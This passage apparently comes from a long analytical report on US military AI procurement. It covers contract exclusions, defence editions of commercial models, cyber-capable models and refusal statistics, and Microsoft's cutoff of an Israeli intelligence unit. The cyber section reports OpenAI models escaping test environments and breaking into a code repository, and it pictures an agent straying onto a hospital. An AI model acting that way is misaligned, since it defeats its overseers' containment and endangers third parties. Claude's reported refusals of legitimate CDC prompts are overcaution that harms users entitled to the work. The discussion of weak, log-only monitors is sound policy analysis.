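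OpenAI also reports an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use its services without a new agreement. That assurance depends on which parts of the department count as intelligence agencies. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that OpenAI already had a separate $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to lead both it and the National Security Agency.

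OpenAI puts more weight on practical control than on this wording. It supplies the model only through the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over the safeguards around it, and has security-cleared engineers working alongside the military. An amended contract in The Intercept's set allows those engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The contract's "System Oversight" section is entirely redacted, so outsiders cannot tell what the engineers may see or stop.

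The department apparently wanted a model that refused less, since one version of the contract it released calls for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this phrase in a draft and that the signed agreement omits it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and on February 6 both sides signed a document accepting a version with the same number as the released one. A government lawyer confirmed that the text was final, then within hours told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. Without the signed text, it is safe to say only that the department asked for minimal refusal rates.

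### Google and the suppliers with unpublished terms

The public knows about Google's classified agreement from an April 28 report by The Information, a technology news site, which relied on a single unnamed source. Google confirmed the deal that day, according to The Next Web. The agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives the department access to Google's Gemini models through an API, which lets the department's own software send them requests.

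The exclusion in Google's contract is worded differently from OpenAI's. As quoted by The Next Web, it says the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, a category that includes target selection, without "appropriate human oversight and control". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told reporters that such wording has no legal weight, according to The Decoder. It indicates that Google would not welcome these uses, but the department would not breach the contract by going ahead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center adds that "appropriate human oversight" need not put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The oversight qualification may also apply to surveillance, in which case the sentence does not discourage mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone oversees it.

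Another clause denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps that decision for itself.

xAI made its deal in February. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* describes it as having no apparent restrictions, which is as much as anyone can say about an unpublished contract. The papers that The Intercept received on xAI and Google contain no oversight section like OpenAI's. That proves little, because in September the government had yet to hand over those companies' contracts for classified networks.

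On May 1 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight suppliers: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Meta was not listed. The announcement gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and quotes no clauses. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* says the other suppliers "presumably" accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but this is a guess, and Google's reported terms are evidence against it. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one supplier said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The article does not name the supplier, which could be OpenAI. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether they were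 identical.

| Supplier | Permitted use | Named exclusion | Force of the exclusion | May it refuse a lawful operation? | Safeguards and staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (weapons) | All lawful purposes | Independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Customer's promise that restates existing rules | No such right in the published clauses | OpenAI runs the safeguards; cleared engineers on site |
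| OpenAI (surveillance) | All lawful purposes | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Customer's promise that appears to go beyond existing law | Could object to a lawful use that breaks the promise | As above |
| Google (as leaked) | Any lawful government purpose | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate oversight | Statement of intent | No; the contract denies any veto | Google adjusts safety settings on request; staff terms unknown |
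| xAI (SpaceX) | Lawful operational use | None public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | Lawful operational use | None public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### A drone swarm under two of the contracts

Suppose a commander wants a language model to direct forty armed drones in an attack limited to missile launchers in one valley for two hours. The model compares the drones' video, selects which vehicles to strike and assigns a drone to each, and nobody approves the individual strikes. The senior officials named in Directive 3000.09 have approved the weapon, so current policy allows the order.

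If the model is OpenAI's, the exclusion clause gives the company little basis to object. The department would argue that the promise does not apply because its policy does not require human control over each strike. OpenAI could respond that the directive requires human judgment, and that a commander who never sees the targets is not exercising any. But the department interprets its own directive, and its reviewers have already given their approval.

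The sentence on testing gives OpenAI a stronger argument. If nobody has tried this version of the model with the swarm in realistic conditions, OpenAI can point to a dated requirement that the department has not met. How much this helps depends on who does the testing, and the Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its agency-wide efforts to test major weapons systems.

OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a copy of the model on the device. That is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link. But in the example, the model could run in a data centre and send its choices to the drones over the link, so the cloud-only rule would not prevent the attack.

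OpenAI would still control its safeguards. An engineer at the command might hear of the order, and OpenAI could then set its filters to block the requests. It is unclear whether that would breach the contract, because OpenAI has discretion over the safeguards, the department has a right to every lawful use, and no published clause ranks one above the other. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department violated its terms, but here the department has arguably complied with them.

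OpenAI might not want to object at all. In July it published principles for national security work, which say that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints. The commander in the example did roughly that, although the principles also call for "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate much of targeting. The accompanying post, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), calls the principles consistent with OpenAI's February restrictions. That is hard to accept here, because the February restriction of "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" would forbid the commander's order, while the July principles could permit it.

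Google's contract comes closer to describing the order because it explicitly mentions target selection, but it gives Google even less basis to object. The department would say that the commander's limits are appropriate oversight. If Google disagreed, it would have no veto, and if Gemini refused the task, the department could ask Google to change the settings. Google can still decide what its own engineers build. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. But the reported contract does not let Google decide what the department builds with Gemini.

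Under either contract, the people best placed to stop the attack work for the government. Test officials, military lawyers and the senior reviewers can invoke the directive without needing the supplier's contract.

### Whether the wording adds anything to law

Critics conclude that most of these exclusions have no practical effect. A clause that forbids only what is already illegal places no new limit on the department, and it may weaken if Congress or the Pentagon relaxes the underlying rule. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that his employer was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Warren adds that a standard of "all lawful use" leaves room for serious harm to civilians and civil liberties, because the law places so few limits on autonomous weapons or purchased data.

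Even a clause that repeats the law gives the supplier a contractual remedy. The company could end its service over illegal surveillance without waiting for a court to hear a case from the people under surveillance, but only if it learned of the surveillance.

OpenAI's main reply is that critics are focusing on the least important part of the arrangement. It says its filters and staff let it check for itself that nobody crosses the red lines, and that other developers had relied mostly on usage policies. This is a serious answer if the safeguards can recognise a forbidden use, but Google cannot give it if it has to change its safeguards on request. In a statement printed in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" supporting national security.

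OpenAI also makes a democratic argument that companies should inform decisions about military AI rather than make them alone, and it supports legislation on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The argument is sound but incomplete, because until Congress passes such a law, accepting it leaves the department to set most of its own limits.

The Pentagon's model contract clauses for "unbiased AI", issued in October 2026, include a means of enforcement. They require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that a contractor must answer a written notice of a suspect output within 15 business days, and that the department treats compliance as a material requirement, which gives it grounds to act if the contractor does not correct the problem. The White House memorandum behind the clauses does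 not apply to national security systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, so the clauses may not cover the classified deals. A weapons exclusion in the same form would name the forbidden use, require the department to answer a supplier's notice by a deadline, and make an uncorrected violation a breach. No exclusion that OpenAI has published or that reporters have described for Google works this way.

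### What several suppliers do to one supplier's leverage

Since its break with Anthropic, the department has tried not to depend on any one developer. In May it promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", and its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told reporters that avoiding reliance on one supplier was a priority. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the GenAI.mil platform at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

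Using several suppliers is ordinary good purchasing, and it protects soldiers from an outage or a bad update, but it also weakens every supplier's limits. An officer whose request one model refuses can send it to another, so in practice the loosest limit among the models good enough for the job is the one that applies. Termination by a supplier also has less force, because the department would lose some integration work but keep the capability. The pressure on suppliers starts before they sign. Warren cites reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations, and she suspects that this was part of the deals' purpose.

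OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer. If all the suppliers had adopted the same exclusions, the Pentagon would have gained nothing by switching between them. Google's looser terms suggest that OpenAI's did not become the standard. Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against their company's deal, but Google went ahead. In 2018, the Pentagon had lost Google as its partner on Maven after a similar revolt. By April 2026 it had other suppliers, since OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply its classified networks.

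Suppliers keep some leverage because models are not interchangeable. A team that has tested a targeting tool with one model should test it again before switching to another, and a developer whose model is far ahead of the rest can still ask for conditions. A supplier with enough other customers can also afford to refuse. According to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, Anthropic announced a discount on Claude on October 27 for public bodies at every level of American government, and says about 500 of them already use Claude.

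## Defence editions of commercial models and their safeguards

A contract settles what the Department of War may ask of a model, but the model may still refuse. How often it refuses depends partly on which edition the department receives. A defence edition is a version of a commercial model that a developer supplies to military or intelligence customers with different safeguards or terms. The developer can make one by changing the model's training, the filters around it, the usage policy or the computers it runs on.

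### From commercial Claude to Claude Gov

Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so a military that wants fewer of them usually has to ask the developer to retrain the model. Filters run separately, so a developer can remove them for one customer without changing the model. Hosting determines who can monitor for breaches of the usage policy, because a developer that hands its model over to a classified network can no longer see what people type into it.

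Claude Gov is the best documented defence edition because Anthropic's lawsuit put its design on the record. According to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, commercial Claude has a safeguard that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker safeguard that records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

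Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to turn purchased phone-location records into profiles of everyone who attended a protest in Ohio. The monitor might give the prompt a high score, but the model would answer or refuse according to its training, and the score would stay in a log that Anthropic cannot open. If the model answered, the analyst would arguably have broken Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance without the company being able to find out. An inspector general with access to the log could find the prompt, so the scores may still be worth keeping.

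Since the monitor cannot block a prompt, any refusal that Anthropic has built into Claude Gov must come from training. But training is a poor way to enforce a rule about use, because the model has only the information it is given. A request to sort forty vehicles by type looks the same whether an officer will check the list or a drone will act on it. Anthropic could therefore put its two limits only in the contract.

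Claude Gov's looser usage policy permits work such as offensive cyber operations, but these permissions would have little effect if the model still refused the work, so its training has to change along with the policy.

Claude also received security certification in June 2025, when the department and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, authorised it at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. This certification covers the protection of data on the servers, not how the model answers. Two months later Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov, its edition for national security users, to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

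### The refusals on record

The best-known refusals of government requests involved commercial Claude and a civilian agency, not Claude Gov or the military. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the CDC not having the version tailored for government. Judge Lin did not describe the prompts, but public health staff have to ask about dangerous pathogens, and safeguards meant to stop bioterrorists could easily block those questions.

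Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to adapt access to suit the agency's mission. The government's lawyers mentioned the episode repeatedly in their briefs, but Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence, or that it disliked Anthropic's fix. Anthropic swore that, apart from the argument over usage limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance.

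Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused government users. If the CDC episode was one of them, it is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in a weapon system, because a different edition refused. It does support the more modest worry that supplying the wrong edition can cause delays that a health agency can usually tolerate but a unit under attack cannot. The CDC had a legitimate purpose, yet somebody had to notice the refusals and negotiate a remedy. During the contract talks, an email to the department still described the issue as "now almost resolved".

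### GenAI.mil and its users

Most people in the department use these models through GenAI.mil, the portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials first presented it as a tool for back-office work. The army, navy, marines, air force and space force have since made it their preferred AI system (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). About 3 million military and civilian workers are eligible to use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

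The number of users is less certain. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said on September 22, 2026, that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million used it nearly every day. The next day Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, put the figure at up to 2 million a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher number. A weekly count cannot exceed the total who have ever used the portal, so the officials were probably counting different things. Mazol and Stanley agree that only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before.

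The portal now offers government versions of three products: Gemini for Government, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. ChatGPT Mil can keep a project's files and conversations together for months. Joe Larson, a former Pentagon official and now an OpenAI vice president, promised "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions". *Perilous Surrender*, a hostile Savage Minds essay about the Pentagon's enthusiasm for AI, reprints his statement. In the statement, Larson does not say which requests the military version still refuses or who receives an alert when someone misuses it, both of which a buyer would want to know.

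Of the suppliers, Anthropic had the firmest written limits on use but little practical control over Claude Gov. OpenAI accepted softer wording but says it keeps more control, while Google reportedly adjusts its safety settings on request. Anthropic's arrangement is hard to rank against OpenAI's without knowing what OpenAI's engineers can see.

Mazol also plans to put frontier models on the department's secret and top secret networks and into its special access programmes, which restrict information even further. A model on an unclassified network can still produce sensitive conclusions. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, who sells security products for Broadcom, described a system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans. If asked which units would struggle over the next 60 days, the system could produce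 an assessment of military weakness that appears in none of those documents. A filter that checks prompts for classified words would not flag the question, because it contains none.

By April, staff had used the portal to build 100,000 agents, according to Harper. Each agent gives a model its own instructions and possibly its own tools and data, so it is in effect a new system. Testing Gemini or ChatGPT once does not show how all these agents will behave. Some agents clearly save time. One that a Pentagon task force built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

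### Cyber capability as a danger and a purchase

The difference between editions is unusually easy to measure in cyber work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. OpenAI restricts models that can find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them, because they would help criminals, but a military cyber command may want to buy such a model for the same ability.

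OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved security professionals. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further on specialised cyber tasks and taught to refuse fewer of them. OpenAI compared the two by sending each one requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, and counting how many it completed.

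| Version | Safeguards | Requests completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Filters and trained refusals | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Trained refusals only | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself declined nearly all of them, whereas retraining had a much larger effect. The filters may matter more for everyday defensive work, which OpenAI acknowledges they sometimes block. OpenAI also designed and ran this test. Still, a military that negotiates only over filters could get a model that refuses most of its hardest cyber tasks.

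OpenAI rated both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High but not Critical. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of verified Daybreak Red customers, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. It planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks, the article reports. A Critical rating has therefore limited who can use the model but has not prevented its release.

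The conditions for joining Daybreak include identity checks, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations that the work is authorised. They are a sensible way to tell a security firm from a criminal posing as one, but they work less well for a state. A bank that hires a firm to test its defences has agreed to the attack, whereas a cyber command that breaks into a foreign network has its own government's authorisation but not the network owner's consent. An identity check cannot detect that difference, because the cyber command's officers are who they claim to be.

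OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that the company trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". This training should make an agent less likely to move beyond the network it is supposed to test and into someone else's. It does not protect a foreign power station if an officer includes it in the scope.

A military still needs its models to stay within scope. OpenAI warned in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and from misalignment, where the model does things its user did not want. Vetting the user addresses only misuse. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* recounts how OpenAI's 5.6 models escaped from test environments over the summer and broke into part of a major code repository, although OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. An agent that strayed like this during a military operation could attack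 a hospital in a neutral country.

To prevent that incident from happening again, OpenAI put GPT-6 Cyber through a simulation of it and added monitoring. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. These check-ins need a connection to the company, so on an isolated classified network they would have to go to someone inside the government or to one of the few OpenAI engineers with a security clearance.

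### Who has received the cyber models

So far, the government customers OpenAI names are mostly defenders. OpenAI gives NATO's communications agency access to what it calls advanced cybersecurity models, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The EU's cyber agency and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland also have its cyber models, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. The EU agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and developers have fixed them all, so refusing such customers would mean losing real benefits.

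The distinction between defence and attack is already unclear, however. Participants in NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise used Daybreak to build and run agents for "cyber operations", a term that covers attack as well as defence. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* quotes Dylan Browne, who heads the communications agency, as saying that these technologies protect NATO's networks and also "enhance our operational advantage".

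Anthropic took a similar route with Mythos, its own cyber-capable model. It briefed senior officials in several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, and in April it announced Project Glasswing, which deploys Mythos for defensive work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic later gave government partners access and committed resources at no cost to national security customers. News reports cited by the court said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The National Security Agency both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so whether a model promised for defence is used that way depends heavily on which of the agency's offices has access.

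OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped create working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million and describes the 948 more cautiously as potential issues. OpenAI reported its findings so that developers could fix them. An intelligence agency that ran the same search, which any defence ministry could afford, might keep some of the flaws secret to use them.

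None of the known exclusions in Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's contracts mentions cyber operations, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover them either. A contract could in principle forbid attacks on hospitals or water systems, or agents that spread from one network to another without a person's approval.

Some would object that restricting the best models only helps less scrupulous attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Security researchers already make this complaint about Daybreak Blue. It is a good argument for giving defenders capable tools, but a much weaker argument that a military needs an agent with no limit on what it may attack.

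### Who tests the defence edition

Developers' published evaluations of their public models give buyers a rough guide to what a specialised version can do, but can mislead them about what it will refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol, the public model, at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse at finding flaws and writing them up. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test under the standard limit on steps. Sol's results suggested that GPT-5.6-Cyber would refuse about 98 percent of the advanced requests, but it completed 95 percent of them.

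Evaluations of refusals therefore have to test the exact edition the customer will run. Developers do not always publish the results by the time they release a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and promised a system card, the developer's report on a model's test results and risks, "at a later date".

When the department and its cloud providers test a new version of Claude Gov, they compare its answers with answers from other models and from people. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the evaluation. The department has no reason to rate a supplier's model too favourably, but it has more reason to check whether the model does its job than whether it would help an officer break the rules.

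*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the military treat commercial models as replaceable parts and run its own software around them. That software would choose the model, apply the limits, log every step and require a person to approve any consequential action. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. The arrangement would free a military from a supplier's filters and let it keep a version it has already tested. It could not remove refusals trained into a model's weights, although the software could send a refused request to another model. Since the state would own both the limits and the logs, someone inside the state would have to check them.

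The Pentagon has few people for that work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 posts in February 2026 and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that they ran into problems during that gap that more collaboration might have eased. Other offices also test models, so Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil may have been tested despite the vacancies.

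Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while their office reorganised. The office is now under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who pressed Anthropic to drop its limits.

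## Microsoft's cutoff of an Israeli military unit in 2025

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the services it sold to an Israeli military unit after finding evidence for parts of a press report about mass surveillance of Palestinians. The unit appeared to be breaking terms already in force, whereas Anthropic and the Pentagon argued mostly about what a contract should say. This was perhaps the first time since the start of the war in Gaza that a major American technology company had revoked the Israeli army's access to any product, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business.

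### Storage, translation and language models

The services came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which sells many different products that accounts of the case tend to treat as one. An intelligence unit that intercepts a phone call in Arabic can rent storage for the recording, transcribe it with one tool and translate the text into Hebrew with another. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 could then summarise a month of calls or pick out those that mention a meeting. Microsoft can cut off any one of these services and leave the others running.

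Leaked commercial records give a rough idea of what the Israeli military bought from Microsoft. In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, published with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian, reported that translation made up about half of the Defence Ministry's average monthly use of Microsoft's AI services in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The ministry also bought a speech-to-text tool and a document analyser. Its monthly use of all these AI services was 64 times higher in March 2024 than in the month before the war.

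An Associated Press investigation the following month found a much larger increase. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) drew on internal company data and reported that military use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The two investigations used different baselines and may have counted different services. Both baselines were probably low, so the multiples are a poor guide to the absolute amount of use. The data that the military stored on Microsoft's servers only doubled, to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

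An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that the military used Azure to compile phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance, which it transcribed and translated. He could search the text for people giving each other directions, then compare the results with the military's own targeting systems to pinpoint a location. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, although AP did not identify the translation software. The military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, and that analysts and senior officers examine each target independently. It told AP that its AI tools produce targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy".

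Much less is known about OpenAI's models. The army began buying GPT-4 through Azure in August 2023, and its use after the war began was 20 times the pre-war level. The records do not show what soldiers did with it. The ministry intended about a third of its purchases for "air-gapped" systems, which have no internet connection, but the records do not show whether GPT-4 ran on them. AP's data did not specify which OpenAI models the military used. AP noted that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, can invent text that nobody spoke, but did not show that Israel used it. No public evidence shows a language model choosing a target in this case.

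OpenAI said it "does not have a partnership with the IDF", the Israel Defense Forces. That may be accurate, since the military bought the models from Microsoft, but it leaves unclear who was supposed to enforce OpenAI's rules. Even after OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, its usage policies prohibited customers from using its products to develop weapons or harm people. In practice, enforcement was left to Microsoft, which had the contract and ran the servers.

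### The review that found nothing

Microsoft's employees were among those pressing it to act. Combs (2025) reported in *Microsoft Gaza accusations* that several of them interrupted a speech by its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, in spring 2025. In mid-May, Microsoft (2025) said in an unsigned post that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and that it had no evidence that the Defence Ministry had broken its terms of service. Fortune described the post as apparently the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war.

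In the post, Microsoft confirmed that it sold software, cloud services and AI, including translation, to the ministry. It also said that in the weeks after October 7 it had given Israel emergency help in finding hostages, approving some requests and denying others. So Microsoft could judge individual military uses when it chose to, at least for a short time and when the customer had to ask.

Microsoft, with help from an outside firm, based its finding of no evidence on documents and interviews with dozens of employees. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. The first gap probably covers many of the air-gapped systems. IHRB adds that the review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people told investigators the least.

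### The stored phone calls

On August 6, 2025, the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the American National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. They had interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure. By early 2022, engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 were building it.

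Azure let Unit 8200 store the calls of millions of people, while its own servers had room only for those of tens of thousands it classed as suspects. Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, the space that about 200 million hours of audio would take up. The documents do not show how much of that data belonged to Unit 8200 or how much of it consisted of calls.

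Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. One officer said that soldiers in the West Bank who wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason would look through the archive for an excuse.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only 10 minutes of the 2021 meeting, and that the company had never known about any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that it operated within international law to counter terrorism. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was helping or had ever helped it store or process data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold cloud services to the ministry.

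### What Microsoft switched off

On August 15, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the first results to employees on September 25. Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not look at customers' content in this kind of investigation, so the reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access.

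He said Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions, including "specific cloud storage and AI services", but he did not name the unit or say outright that it had broken the terms of service. The press identified the unit as 8200. Microsoft would not confirm this to AP, or explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025).

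Microsoft's final report on the review, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, appeared on June 4, 2026. It leaves the factual findings unchanged and lists what the company still sells to the ministry.

| Service | Reported military use | Disabled in September 2025 | Sold to the ministry in June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud storage | Recordings of phone calls and other military data | Yes, for specified subscriptions | Yes, Azure cloud services |
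| Translation and transcription | Intercepted calls, texts and audio messages | Unclear; Microsoft did not name the AI services | Translation, yes; transcription not mentioned |
| OpenAI's language models | Unknown | Unclear, for the same reason | Not mentioned separately from other AI services |
| Office software and cybersecurity | Office work and defence against cyberattacks | No | Yes |

The cutoff therefore affected storage. It may also have ended one unit's access to GPT-4, but Microsoft has never said so. Hossam Nasr, whom the company had fired after protests, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that most of the military's contract remained intact. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military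 and other state bodies.

### Where the work went

An Israeli security official told AP that the cutoff would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. An official would have an incentive to say this, but there are reasons to believe it. Microsoft's final report refers to press accounts that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, though nobody involved has publicly confirmed that the recordings were moved there. There is better evidence of a wider shift. By May 2026, defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

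Those two companies beat Microsoft in 2021 to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Its terms are reportedly meant to stop them from withdrawing services even if Israel breaks their usual rules, according to *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), an article highly critical of the suppliers. Such terms would make it hard for either company to cut off a military unit as Microsoft did.

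A report in November 2026 described the military's use of Amazon's cloud. In early 2024, a department called Rolling Stone uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for analysis by Amazon's face recognition service, according to The Insider's *Израильская армия загрузила в облако Amazon 3,5 млн фотографий палестинцев*, which relays the Guardian's findings. Sources said soldiers used the pictures to recognise people at temporary checkpoints in Gaza. Amazon's cloud division said it cannot see what customers store, but *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* reports that the department told Amazon about the upload in advance. The upload happened long before Microsoft's cutoff, so it is not evidence of where the phone calls went, but it shows that the military already had another supplier for this kind of work.

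Microsoft continued investigating, and in spring 2026 a team from headquarters travelled to Israel to examine how other military units used Azure. The head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left in May along with several managers responsible for governance. Globes attributes the departures to concern that the Israeli office had not been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Microsoft announced only that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised his record. No Azure for Apartheid, a protest group founded by former employees, accused the company of trying to hide its actions, according to The National (2026). The June report mentions no further cutoffs.

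Protest inside the company also continued. A technician in Italy resigned over Microsoft's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to join a workers' revolt, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026).

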